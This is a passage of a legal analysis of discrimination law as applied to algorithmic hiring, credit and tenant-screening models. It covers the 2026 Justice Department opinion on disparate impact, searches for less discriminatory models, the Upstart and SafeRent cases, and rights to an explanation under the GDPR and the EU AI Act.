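*Incomprehensible Discrimination*, another reply to Barocas and Selbst, is written as a judgment by the supreme court of Zootopia, an imaginary state. The court requires an employer to explain why its model works before it can rely on the model's predictions.

Kim's test would catch many bad models, including one that had learned managers' preference for men. But it may not catch the case that most worried Barocas and Selbst. Suppose the employer counts faulty installations, tests the model on 500 recruits it has never processed, and finds a correlation of 0.35 for men and women alike. The model favours recruits with the technical certificate. The course for it teaches people to avoid faults, but fewer women have the certificate because fewer could afford the course. The data are accurate and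 the connection makes sense. The employer would probably pass Kim's test and satisfy the Zootopian judges, even though women would still be worse off.

For a model like that, Barocas and Selbst are right that a claimant is wrong to look to business necessity for a remedy, and the claimant's best chance is to find a less discriminatory alternative. Kim's more recent work is closer to their pessimism. The Regulatory Review's *Governing Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026) summarises her argument that neither disparate treatment nor disparate impact accounts for the structural nature of algorithmic bias.

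### The Justice Department's opinion

These arguments assume that an employer has to produce serious evidence for its practice. The federal government began to retreat from that position in April 2025 with Executive Order 14281. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers organisations receiving federal money. In March 2026 the Labor Department sent the White House a final rule for review that would cut back its own Title VI regulations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Labor Department Seeks to Alter Bias Shields for Grant Programs* (2026).

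The fullest legal argument for the retreat is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (9 June 2026). The Office, a part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on the law, wrote it for EEOC chair Andrea Lucas. It concluded that the EEOC's reading of Title VII's disparate-impact provisions is unconstitutional, but that the provisions would be constitutional under a much narrower reading.

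On the narrower reading, selection procedures are presumed to be job-related, and an employer only has to show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. A practice can create liability only if it has no plausible connection to the job. The claimant must prove that the particular practice caused the disparity, and her first filing must include facts that make this plausible. She must also prove that another practice would cause less disparity and serve the employer equally well, taking cost into account. She loses if people could reasonably disagree about the cost or effectiveness of her alternative.

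The constitutional argument begins with *Washington v Davis* (1976), in which the Supreme Court held that a neutral law does not violate equal protection merely because it affects one race more than another. The Constitution forbids intentional discrimination by government. The Office reasoned that if unequal results alone expose employers to liability, they will monitor the racial make-up of their workforce and make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. Its main example was *Ricci v DeStefano* (2009), where a city threw out a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. The Office concluded that because the government may not discriminate by race without an extremely strong justification, it may not push employers into doing so.

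The Office therefore read disparate impact as a way to detect hidden intent. If an employer keeps an arbitrary requirement that excludes Black applicants, and turns down an alternative that would cost nothing, a court can reasonably suspect that the employer meant to exclude them. If the employer had an ordinary business reason, the suspicion disappears. The Office relied on *Louisiana v Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court had just narrowed the Voting Rights Act in a similar way. It also relied on *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case in which the Court had warned that liability based solely on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions.

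Under this reading, the employer in the shortlisting example would not need the study of 120 employees, because a model trained on performance ratings is at least plausibly related to performance. The claimant, who has only a rejection email, would need facts about the model's effects before she had any right to ask for them.

The presumption is also easier to defend for a diploma than for an opaque score. A judge who knows that a job requires a diploma can ask whether the requirement is arbitrary. If nobody knows what a score of 61 reflects, the judge can't tell whether the model rewards useful experience or a particular style of page layout. It may also be that nobody at the employer intended the model to reward what it does, so a court that looks only for hidden intent could find none.

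The Office also objected to the Guidelines' standards for validation. It counted 34 "essential" requirements for documenting a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study, and argued that a typical employer could not make sense of them. The complaint is partly fair, since a firm with 40 employees should not need a 192-page manual to choose a typing test. But the requirements the Office quoted as examples include a full description of how the employer measured performance and any adjustment for a restricted range of scores. Both are among the facts needed to judge whether the 0.20 in the study of 120 employees is meaningful.

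### The replies

On 1 July, a group of former EEOC chairs and other officials calling themselves EEO Leaders published a rebuttal, summarised in Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). They pointed out that since 1964 Title VII has also prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, wording that is hard to read as a rule about motive alone. The Office had relied on Justice Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined. They also objected that *Callais* was about drawing electoral districts by race, and that the Office had no evidence that disparate-impact law leads employers to make decisions based on race. They called the doctrine "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers check automated systems for unjustified barriers.

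In a guide to the opinion, the National Women's Law Center, an advocacy group, answered that the law has never imposed liability for a statistical disparity alone, because an employer can defend itself by justifying the policy behind the disparity. It also warned employers that they would follow the opinion at their own risk.

The critics have a much better argument on the statute. The 1991 Act requires the employer to "demonstrate" job-relatedness, which it defines as meeting the burdens of both production and persuasion. A presumption in the employer's favour reverses this. The Office's examples of presumptively job-related requirements include aptitude tests and high school graduation, the same requirements that Duke Power lost over in *Griggs*. A "rational" purpose may also be a weaker standard than the one in *Wards Cove*, and Congress passed the Act because it thought *Wards Cove* had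 gone too far in employers' favour. The Office argued that in *Griggs*, given the company's history and the date it introduced the tests, there was at least a serious risk that the discrimination was intentional. But the Court decided the case on the assumption that it was not.

The constitutional question is more open. The Supreme Court expressly declined to decide it in *Ricci*, and the majority in *Callais* was willing to narrow a long-standing civil rights statute. The Center's point about justification weakens the Office's argument about incentives but does not fully answer it, because an employer unsure of its validation study may still prefer to adjust its results. The Office's argument is also mostly about race. Courts apply a less demanding constitutional test to sex classifications, so the argument fits the woman in the shortlisting example less well than a claimant alleging race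 discrimination. The Office left age claims aside because age does not receive the same constitutional protection.

### What the opinion changes

The opinion governs the executive branch, including the EEOC, which had begun to drop its disparate-impact investigations months earlier, according to Smith (2025) in *Compliance Roundup*. It does not bind courts, which do not always follow the Office. In March 2026, a federal court in California rejected the Office's reading of a different statute, on funding for the consumer finance regulator, according to the National Women's Law Center. A rejected applicant must still file a charge with the EEOC before suing under Title VII, but she can then sue even if the agency does nothing. However, she loses an investigator with legal powers to obtain the employer's records, which matters a good deal if she has no figures of her own.

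She may also have a claim under state law. Epstein Becker Green, a law firm, lists eight states that have kept or expanded disparate-impact liability: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Illinois, Massachusetts, Minnesota, New Jersey and New York. Some states also have rules that reward employers for testing their systems. An employer that hires nationally would take a considerable risk if it stopped validating its model because of the opinion.

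As of early December 2026, the EEOC does not appear to have finished rescinding the Uniform Guidelines. Its regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November, effective in January 2027, according to the National Law Review, and the proposal had gone to the White House for review by October. The agency has already acted on related guidance. It rescinded its affirmative action guidance on 30 June, then voted on 28 October to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records and announced the vote the next day.

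The planned rule covers the parts of the Guidelines that interpret Title VII, and a separate agenda item covers the rest. The duty to keep records still applies for now. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, reports that in June a White House office extended its approval of the recordkeeping requirements, without changes, until June 2029. A claimant would find figures such as 300 and 210 in those records.

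The EEOC has said that its rescission would not affect how other agencies use the Guidelines. But the federal government's personnel office, OPM, has already deleted references to them from its hiring regulations, citing the June opinion.

Rescinding the Guidelines would affect private lawsuits less than the debate over it suggests. The Guidelines never bound courts, and since *Loper Bright v Raimondo* (2024) judges must decide the best reading of a statute themselves, which also limits the weight of the June opinion. *Albemarle*, in which the Supreme Court objected to vague ratings and unrepresentative samples, would remain binding. But employers would lose a common reference for what a good validation study contains. SIOP (2025), the professional society of industrial psychologists, argued that without this framework "merit" could come to mean whatever an individual manager believes it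 is.

### Credit and housing

Federal agencies have also moved against disparate impact under the different statutes that apply to lenders and landlords. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to remove it from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed to delete its regulation on discriminatory effects, which set out how the burden of proof shifts between the parties in housing cases.

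If an agency withdraws its rule on disparate impact, the statute behind the rule still applies. The Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, so a tenant rejected because of a screening score can still bring one in court, subject to the limits the Court described. Borrowers are in a weaker position because the Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows such claims, and that Act lacks the wording about effects that the Court relied on in the housing case. A bank whose credit model disadvantages women might therefore win on the ground that the statute covers only disparate treatment, without showing that the model predicts anything.

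## Whether a less discriminatory model was available

An employer with good evidence that its model predicts performance can still lose if another model would have met its needs equally well and excluded fewer women. In Europe and Britain, this question is part of the necessity step of proportionality, so the employer has to show that no such model was available. Under Title VII, the claimant has to show an alternative, and the employer is liable if it "refuses to adopt" that alternative. If nobody looked for another model, the missing evidence weakens the employer's case in Europe and Britain and the claimant's case in the United States.

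American law has not always divided the burden of proof this way. Soon after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court held in *Robinson v Lorillard* that an employer claiming business necessity had to show that it had no acceptable alternative. In *Albemarle*, the Supreme Court said the claimant could show an alternative after the employer had made its case. Congress wrote that order into the 1991 Act. It defined an alternative by the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*, but that law was also unclear.

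Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that employers should have to prove, as part of business necessity, that they made a reasonable search for a less discriminatory model before using one. They note that the 1978 Guidelines already expected a search, and that an appeals court again counted alternatives as part of the employer's burden in *EEOC v Dial* (2006). Their practical argument is better than their textual one. Developers already compare many models to find the most accurate, while a claimant may have neither the data nor the money to train even one. But the Act requires claimants to show an alternative, and a court would need some boldness to shift that burden to employers.

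### Many models of similar accuracy

For most prediction tasks, developers can build many models that are about equally accurate but give different results for some individuals. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. For example, suppose five men and five women apply for a job that three of the men and three of the women would do well. Model A shortlists four men (three of them suitable) and two women (both suitable). Model B shortlists three men (two of them suitable) and three women (all suitable). Each model judges eight of the ten applicants correctly, but only model A shortlists more men than women.

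A model is on the accuracy-disparity frontier if no other possible model has a smaller gap in selection rates and is at least as accurate. If the employer's model is not on the frontier, a less discriminatory model exists that is at least as accurate.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, worked out when equalizing selection rates must reduce accuracy. To apply their reasoning to the shortlisting example, suppose 280 of the men and 230 of the women would do the job well. A perfect model would shortlist those 510 people, with a selection-rate ratio of 0.82. To shortlist 255 of each sex, it would have to replace 25 suitable men with 25 unsuitable women, and 485 of the 510, or 95%, would still be suitable. Equal rates therefore must reduce accuracy only if more than 95% of the people on the original shortlist are suitable. An employer whose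 shortlist is 60% suitable cannot claim that the gap was mathematically unavoidable.

This calculation defeats a weak defence, but it doesn't give the claimant an alternative model, because it assumes that somebody knows who would succeed, and no model can learn that perfectly from CVs. In a dispute, the question is whether someone could actually have built a better model, and the usual way to find out is to search for one.

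### How a search works

The developer first chooses how to measure performance and disparity, and obtains or estimates the sex or race of the people in its data. In the example, it could measure performance by the number of people on a 510-person shortlist who would do the job well, and disparity by the selection-rate ratio.

The next step is to produce candidate models, which can be done by changing the inputs, the treatment of missing data, the training settings or what the model predicts. Black and colleagues mention that models for selecting tax audits had a smaller disparity when they predicted how much money an audit would recover instead of whether there was fraud, a change that required no new data. The easiest method is to train the same kind of model again with a different random seed or a random resample of the training data.

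The developer needs three separate sets of data: one to train the candidate models, one to compare them, and one to test the chosen model. If it picks the model with the smallest gap out of 100, part of that result is luck, so it can measure the real improvement only on data it didn't use to make the choice.

It then discards candidate models that perform too badly and chooses the remaining one with the smallest gap, after checking that that model has not moved the disadvantage to another group, for example by rejecting older applicants in order to help women.

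Finally, the developer has to decide when to stop searching. If every candidate comes from the same random retraining, each of 101 models is equally likely to have the smallest gap, so after 100 attempts the chance that the next one beats them all is 1 in 101. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) draws on the economics of search, which studies when further searching stops being worthwhile. But 100 unsuccessful retrainings don't show what a new input or a different target would have achieved. Black and colleagues want firms to record why they stopped and to search longer where the disparity is larger.

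Laufer and colleagues tested the cheap method on two public datasets. For each type of model they trained 10,000 versions, drew up to 100 at random, chose the one with the smallest gap on the evaluation data, and checked it on new data. They repeated the draw 2,000 times. The larger dataset, called Adult, involves predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year:

| Model and method | Change in the selection gap (percentage points) | Change in utility | Chose the model that proved best on new data |
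|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampled data | −4.5 | −0.011 (not significant) | 73% |
| Logistic regression, resampled data | −1.7 | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest, new seeds | −0.6 | +0.013 | 30% |
| Random forest, resampled data | −1.0 | +0.012 | 37% |

Utility here rises when a model finds the right people and falls when it picks the wrong ones. With random forests, the search slightly reduced the gap and also improved performance. The search produced no significant reduction on the other dataset, German Credit, which is much smaller and had little disparity to begin with.

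As the last column shows, more than 60% of the time an honest search with random forests passed over the model that later proved least discriminatory. So if a rejected model in a developer's records later turned out better, that alone does not prove bad faith. But if a rejected model already had a much smaller gap and equal performance when the employer turned it down, Black and colleagues would treat that as evidence that the employer knew of an alternative and refused it.

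Laufer and colleagues describe a more ambitious method, in which Gillis and co-authors used exact optimisation to find the least discriminatory linear model for a given dataset within limits on both kinds of error. For models in general, Laufer and colleagues proved that deciding whether any less discriminatory model exists is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But they also showed that a developer with full information about the population could efficiently get as close to the best model as it liked. A deployer can therefore fairly say that it could not find the very best model, but it has less excuse for missing one that was much better than the model it used.

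### Alternatives built with hindsight

Claimants can cheat at this exercise too. An expert who obtains the employer's old data and the 2,000 applications can write a rule that stores the right answer for every past employee and shortlists the same share of men and women among the new applicants. This rule would beat the employer's model on both accuracy and equality of selection rates, but it would be useless for the next round of hiring.

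Laufer and colleagues would ask whether an alternative model is "reasonably projected" to be as accurate as the model in use, and significantly less discriminatory, when applied to people whose data wasn't used to develop it. A court would have to consider how complicated the alternative is and how much data supports it. The researchers concede that this judgment can't be reduced to a formula.

Evidence that a less discriminatory model was available may emerge only after the employer has chosen. Two models may look identical during development, so the employer picks one arbitrarily, and a year of applications then shows that the other would have shortlisted more women. Laufer and colleagues would judge whether the employer was at fault by the data it had when it chose. The later data are still relevant to which model it should use from now on. A court could reasonably refuse damages for the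 first year and still order the employer to switch models.

### Proving that an alternative exists without building it

A claimant who cannot afford to train a large model may still be able to estimate the frontier. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the disputed model's size and how much data its developer used.

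The claimant trains small models on the sample, each with a different penalty for unequal selection rates, and plots each model's prediction error against its gap in selection rates. The lower edge of the points is the frontier for small models, which shows the smallest gap they achieved at each level of error. She then fits a formula with seven constants that describes the shape of the frontier and how it falls as models and datasets grow, and uses it to predict the frontier for a model as large as the employer's. If the employer's model has a much larger gap than the predicted frontier at the same error, a less discriminatory model that is equally accurate should exist.

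Cen and colleagues derived the formula under simplifying assumptions, including that a person's other features are unrelated to the protected characteristic. They then tested it on artificial data that violated this assumption. They generated 10,000 invented people with 20 features each and trained small neural networks of several sizes, with 100 settings of the penalty and three runs of each. The predicted curves followed the observed frontiers well, though imperfectly, and several sets of constants fitted about equally well.

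According to the paper, as few as seven small models could be enough. That number is a count of the adjustable constants in its formula. A formula with seven such constants can often pass through seven points whether or not it is right, so there would be no data left to check it against. If all seven models were the same size, they also couldn't be used to find how the frontier moves with size. The paper's experiments used hundreds of models and no real applicants.

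A court should therefore hesitate to find an employer liable on such a curve alone. Cen and colleagues suggest a more modest use: supporting a request for access to the model and its data. The method seems well suited to that, because a judge deciding whether to order disclosure needs only a decent reason to think there is evidence to find.

### Is a loss of one percentage point too much?

Suppose someone searches for alternatives to the employer's shortlisting model and finds one that shortlists 275 men and 235 women. The selection-rate ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.85. Of the 510 people on the new list, 301 (59%) would do the job well, compared with 306 (60%) on the old one.

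The law is unclear on whether the second model is good enough. In 1988 Justice O'Connor wrote in *Watson v Fort Worth Bank* that an alternative must be equally effective and that its cost matters, but she spoke for only part of the Court. A majority adopted her view in *Wards Cove*, and Congress then rejected it. Some courts still require alternatives to be "equally effective" or "equally valid", while the EEOC has suggested "comparably effective". *Lorillard* held that some extra administrative expense does not excuse discrimination, but the Justice Department's 2026 opinion would resolve reasonable doubts against the claimant. In Europe, a court could weigh the small loss against the benefit to women.

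Lenders have had to choose working rules without waiting for the courts. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three recurring ones: accepting an alternative that is within one or two percentage points of the current model, within the current model's margin of error, or still better than an earlier version of the system. The second model meets the first rule.

The parties should ask whether the loss of one percentage point is real before arguing about it. Suppose all 2,000 applicants did a work trial that showed who was good. An expert might treat the two shortlists as separate samples of 510 people. The standard error of the difference is about 15.7 people, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 36 fewer good candidates to 26 more. On that calculation, the models are practically impossible to tell apart.

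But the two lists are not separate samples, because most of the same people are on both:

| | On both lists | Only on the old list | Only on the new list |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 450 | 60 | 60 |
| Would do the job well | 270 | 36 | 31 |

The 450 people on both lists cannot make either model look better. Only the 120 others can, and a paired comparison uses only them:

√(60 × 0.600 × 0.400 + 60 × 0.517 × 0.483) ≈ 5.4

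The loss of five good candidates is now about 0.9 standard errors. The interval narrows to between 16 fewer good candidates and 6 more, or from 3.1 percentage points worse to 1.1 better. This is still compatible with no loss, but it doesn't show that the models are equal, because a loss of three points is also possible.

With ten times as many applicants and the same proportions, the new list would have 50 fewer good candidates out of 5,100, with an interval of about 16 to 84. The employer could then show that the new model is worse, but also that the loss is probably under two percentage points, which is unlikely to do the business serious harm. An employer filling 100 posts from the original 510 would have about three good candidates for each post with either list, and would still interview them.

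For these reasons the second model should normally count as effective enough for a shortlist. That could change if the model made the final hiring decision and a bad choice was dangerous, as with airline pilots.

Most employers don't give every applicant a work trial, and they have no performance records for the 60 people who appear only on the new list. The comparison depends on those people. An employer that wants to show an alternative is worse may have to hire, or at least test, some applicants its model would have turned down.

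### Upstart and its monitor

Upstart, an American company whose model helps banks decide on personal loans, spent three years in a dispute over this kind of difference. In 2020 a borrowers' group criticised Upstart for using information about applicants' education. Upstart, the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed that the law firm Relman Colfax would examine the model as an independent monitor.

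Relman Colfax, the monitor of Upstart's lending model, found that Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90% of white applicants'. It searched for alternatives by trying different combinations of inputs and training settings. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) reports two of the results in detail. Upstart measured performance with a confidential error score. Model 2 reduced the disparity, but its error score was 4.8 points higher than that of Upstart's model. Model 4 raised every group's relative approval rate to at least 90%, but its error score was 15.3 points higher than that of Upstart's model.

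The monitor estimated that if Upstart tested its own model again on similar data, the average score would fall within 10 points of the original about 68% of the time. Upstart had accepted that uncertainty when it launched the model, so the monitor thought a court might well treat any alternative within that range as good enough, which would include Model 2 but not Model 4.

Upstart objected that this was the wrong comparison. When it considered a new model, it tested both models on the same data at least 15 times and looked at the paired differences, as described above. It also argued that its business depended on the most accurate predictions possible because outside investors supplied the money.

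The monitor had some evidence that small differences in performance shrank in practice. It trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a less discriminatory alternative on older loans. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, and it did better on two of the five portions of those later loans. However, the monitor had used data from the later period to decide which inputs to remove, so the later loans were not an independent test.

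It also estimated the financial effects, assuming that Upstart's existing predictions were exactly right. Model 2 would increase accepted loans by 3.7%, which would bring Upstart more fees, but it would reduce its partners' expected profit by 3.6%. Model 4 would increase accepted loans by 10.5% and reduce the partners' expected profit by 12.2%.

Upstart replaced its model before the monitor could recommend Model 2. According to Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), Upstart adopted nearly all of the other recommendations, including a search for less discriminatory models whenever a group's approval rate fell below 90% of the comparison group's. But Upstart and the monitor never agreed on how much performance an alternative model could lose. Upstart proposed its own alternative, but the monitor did not validate the company's claims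 about it.

Upstart was right that, statistically, it makes sense to compare two models on the same people to find out whether one is worse. A further problem with the monitor's range is that it shrinks as testing improves. In the shortlisting example, the equivalent range is about 2.2 percentage points with 510 people on the list and 0.7 with 5,100, so the small employer would have to accept a one-point loss that the large employer could refuse.

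But the monitor was right that a real difference can be too small to matter, and a paired test alone can't show whether it is. Better evidence is how much money the loss in performance would cost and how large a loss the company tolerates elsewhere. Some lenders keep using a model until its performance has dropped by 5%, so they would struggle to call a smaller drop unacceptable in an alternative. Upstart usually updated its model only for a gain of at least one point, so it could hardly have objected to a loss of half a point. Whether a loss of 4.8 points was acceptable is more debatable, but a court could have weighed the estimated 3.6% fall in partners' profit.

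Searching for a less discriminatory model is nearly pointless if the firm refuses any loss of performance. Developers tune the original model to score as well as possible on the chosen measure, so alternatives usually score slightly worse. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) interviewed people who do this work and found that some firms allow no drop in performance. One participant said that many institutions want "a credible performance of doing the LDA [less discriminatory algorithm] search" to satisfy the regulator. A long search log is weak evidence if the firm's rules almost never allowed it to adopt the alternatives it found.

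### The SafeRent settlement

A less discriminatory alternative can be to limit a model's use rather than replace it. In *Louis v SafeRent Solutions*, Black and Hispanic tenants with housing vouchers sued a company that sold landlords a screening score. They argued that the score relied on credit history and gave no weight to the vouchers, which pay much of a tenant's rent. In November 2024 a federal judge in Massachusetts approved a settlement of about $2.3 million. SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing, but it also agreed that for five years it would give landlords a score for applicants with vouchers only if an outside organisation acceptable to the claimants had validated the score.

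The settlement would give another claimant only weak evidence that landlords can manage without the score. Companies settle to avoid legal costs and the risk of a larger loss, and may accept a term that damages their business if a trial could damage it more. No court decided whether screening without the score worked as well for landlords, who bear the loss when rent goes unpaid. The Federal Rules of Evidence also restrict the use of a settlement to prove that the disputed claim was valid.

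Later outcomes would be much better evidence. If landlords accepted more voucher holders without the score, and arrears and evictions stayed the same, a claimant could argue from that experience that the score was unnecessary. If arrears rose, that would help the defendant in a later case.

### Is choosing a model for its results discrimination?

If the shortlisting employer adopts the second model, 25 fewer men get an interview. A man who loses his place could complain that the employer chose the model because it selected fewer men. His best authority is *Ricci v DeStefano*, in which the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam. White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well on it sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them five to four. The city had acted because of race, which it could justify only with a "strong basis in evidence" that using the results would have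 made it liable for disparate impact.

New Haven had no such basis, partly because it could not show an equally valid alternative. The written exam counted for 60% of the mark and the oral exam for 40%. Giving the oral exam more weight would have helped Black candidates, but the Court saw no evidence that the new weights would identify good officers equally well. The Court added that changing the weights after the exam might well have broken a separate rule in Title VII against altering test results because of race. That rule also covers sex and forbids different cut-offs for different groups.

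Black and colleagues reply to a related objection based on the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious college admissions. That decision concerned using race to decide on individual applicants. A developer who compares models by their effects on groups makes no decision about any individual, and the chosen model then applies the same rule to everyone. The civil rights statutes also require employers to avoid unnecessary disparate impacts, which is difficult without looking at those impacts.

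*Ricci* supports this reply up to a point. The Court said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. The firefighters had studied for an exam and taken it under announced rules. Nobody has a comparable claim to a place on a shortlist from a model the employer has not yet used.

The reply weakens the more the employer's choice of model depends on the actual applicants' results. If the employer compares candidate models on old data and then scores the 2,000 applications once, it is designing a test. If it scores them, sees 300 men and 210 women, and runs other models on the same people until it likes the numbers, it is doing something close to what New Haven did. Black and colleagues themselves accept that some techniques, such as training a model to equalise selection rates, may raise legal concerns. And if the employer keeps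 searching until the results for men and women are exactly equal, and accepts a large loss of accuracy to get there, the model starts to look like a quota even though it applies the same rule to everyone.

The objection also conflicts with Title VII. If considering group results were enough to make a choice discriminatory, an employer could not safely adopt even a more accurate and less discriminatory model after comparing models on both measures. Yet under Title VII, employers are expected to adopt alternatives that claimants identify by those same measures. A court could avoid the contradiction only by narrowing disparate-impact liability, as the Justice Department now proposes.

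An employer can reduce the risk by searching for a less discriminatory model before it uses one, setting the acceptable loss of accuracy in advance, and recording a job-related reason for the change. Suppose the second model gives less weight to the certificate and more to years of relevant work, and predicts performance about equally well. The man who lost his place would then have to challenge a change that makes sense without the figures for men and women.

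## Explaining one person's decision

Selection rates and validation studies describe groups of applicants, but the claimant will also want to know why the employer rejected her in particular. The employer could describe what the system does, which is to read a CV and predict the rating a manager would give that person after a year. The employer could explain why her CV scored 61, for instance because the model deducts points for a career break. Or it could explain why a score of 61 was a good reason to reject someone, for instance because people with such scores made more faulty installations in a work trial.

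Only the explanation about the work trial is a justification. An accurate account of why she scored 61 might show that the employer broke the law. For this reason, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues, using credit scoring as its example, that law needs justifiable AI more than explainable AI. In a 2025 article on recruitment claims, Grozdanovski also separates the logic behind an AI output from a person's reasons for relying on it.

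The legal rights to an explanation mostly concern how a system works and why it produced a result. A claimant still needs discrimination law to make the employer show that the result was a good reason to act.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading European case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because it considered her creditworthiness poor. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her automatically.

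The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that the information was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. The agency had sent her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. Oddly, the score suggested that her credit was very good. The agency gave her no more information after losing, the City of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling, and CK went to court.

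The Vienna court asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert listed the data the agency had used about CK (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores the agency had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this.

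The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation. The agency had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. A formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The right exists so that people can contest automated decisions, and few could do so with only a formula. The complexity of the calculation did not excuse the agency from explaining it. The court suggested that the Austrian judges might accept an explanation of how far different data about CK would have changed the result.

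The words "actually applied" matter because the agency's explanation about equal weighting did not seem to fit the assessment that lost CK her contract. If the two results did differ, the agency had to explain the difference, and a plausible account of some other calculation would not be enough.

But the court did not give CK the list of other people's scores that she could have used to check the explanation. If an explanation contains trade secrets or other people's data, the company must give that information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), an academic commentary, notes that consumers therefore still cannot demand the weights directly. CK could insist on a true explanation, but she might have to rely on a judge to verify it.

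This right covers only fully automated decisions. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a bank employee who refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation. The rule does not apply unless the employee is just rubber-stamping the recommendation. The court had narrowed this gap in a 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it treated the credit score itself as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. In the shortlisting example, nobody read the CVs that scored below 65, so the claimant could probably use the right. Britain kept a similar right of access when it left the EU, and its courts may consider the judgment but do not have to follow it.

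### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions people make with the help of AI. It applies if a deployer relied on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that filter job applications or score creditworthiness. The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Grozdanovski thinks rejected job applicants may find this easier to use than the GDPR.

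It is less clear when claimants can start using the right to an explanation in Article 86. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act as amended in July 2026. The general start date was 2 August 2026, and legislators did not postpone Article 86. But they did postpone, until 2 December 2027, the rules that classify recruitment and credit systems as high-risk. A deployer could argue that no such system is legally high-risk until then, so nobody has the right yet. The claimant could answer that Article 86 refers to a list of systems already in the Act, and that legislators could have postponed the article if they had wanted to.

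Another clause may exclude the employer's current model for longer. If a private operator's high-risk system was in use before the postponed rules apply, the Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly. Read literally, the clause limits Article 86 too. The claimant's argument about the start date seems slightly better to me than the deployer's, but an applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone before December 2027.

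### Reasons for refusing a loan

In the United States, Title VII gives a rejected job applicant no right to an explanation, but lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. According to Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, the lender must state all the "principal reasons", and these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of credit history" can be enough.

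Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2022 that this duty to explain applied in full to lenders using complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the duty did not change. In April 2026 the Bureau finalised its plan to remove disparate impact from the same regulation and left the duty to explain in place. A lender may therefore have to tell a woman that a gap in her employment counted against her, although the regulation no longer recognises a claim that counting such gaps has an unequal effect.

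### How explanation methods work

If nobody can read the reasons off the model itself, the deployer needs a post-hoc explanation, the kind that the vendor's explanation tool produces. Suppose the claimant took a two-year career break and does not have the technical certificate. The employer runs four versions of her CV through the model:

| Version of the CV | Score |
|---|---|
| Her own: career break, no certificate | 61 |
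| No break, no certificate | 66 |
| Break, certificate | 67 |
| No break, certificate | 74 |

A feature-attribution method divides the difference between her score and that of a reference applicant among the features. If the reference is the last CV in the table, there are 13 points to divide. Removing the break first adds 5 points, and adding the certificate then adds 8. In the opposite order, the certificate adds 6 and removing the break adds 7. The method averages over both orders:

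Break: (5 + 7)/2 = 6 points

Certificate: (8 + 6)/2 = 7 points

These averages are called Shapley values, and the best-known software for them is SHAP. With 30 features, there would be more than a billion versions of the CV to score, so the software usually estimates the values or uses a shortcut that suits the type of model.

LIME, another popular method, makes many altered copies of one input, has the model score them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the outcome as a local account of which features moved the prediction. This account may reveal little about how the model treats a very different CV.

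A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. For example, without the career break, the claimant would have scored 66, above the cut-off of 65.

### What the career break proves

That sentence explains the refusal well. The break lowered her score by five points and she missed the cut-off by four, so she would have reached it without the break.

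It also gives her evidence of indirect discrimination, because she can now name the practice that kept her from getting a place. She still has to show that deducting points for career breaks puts women in general at a disadvantage.

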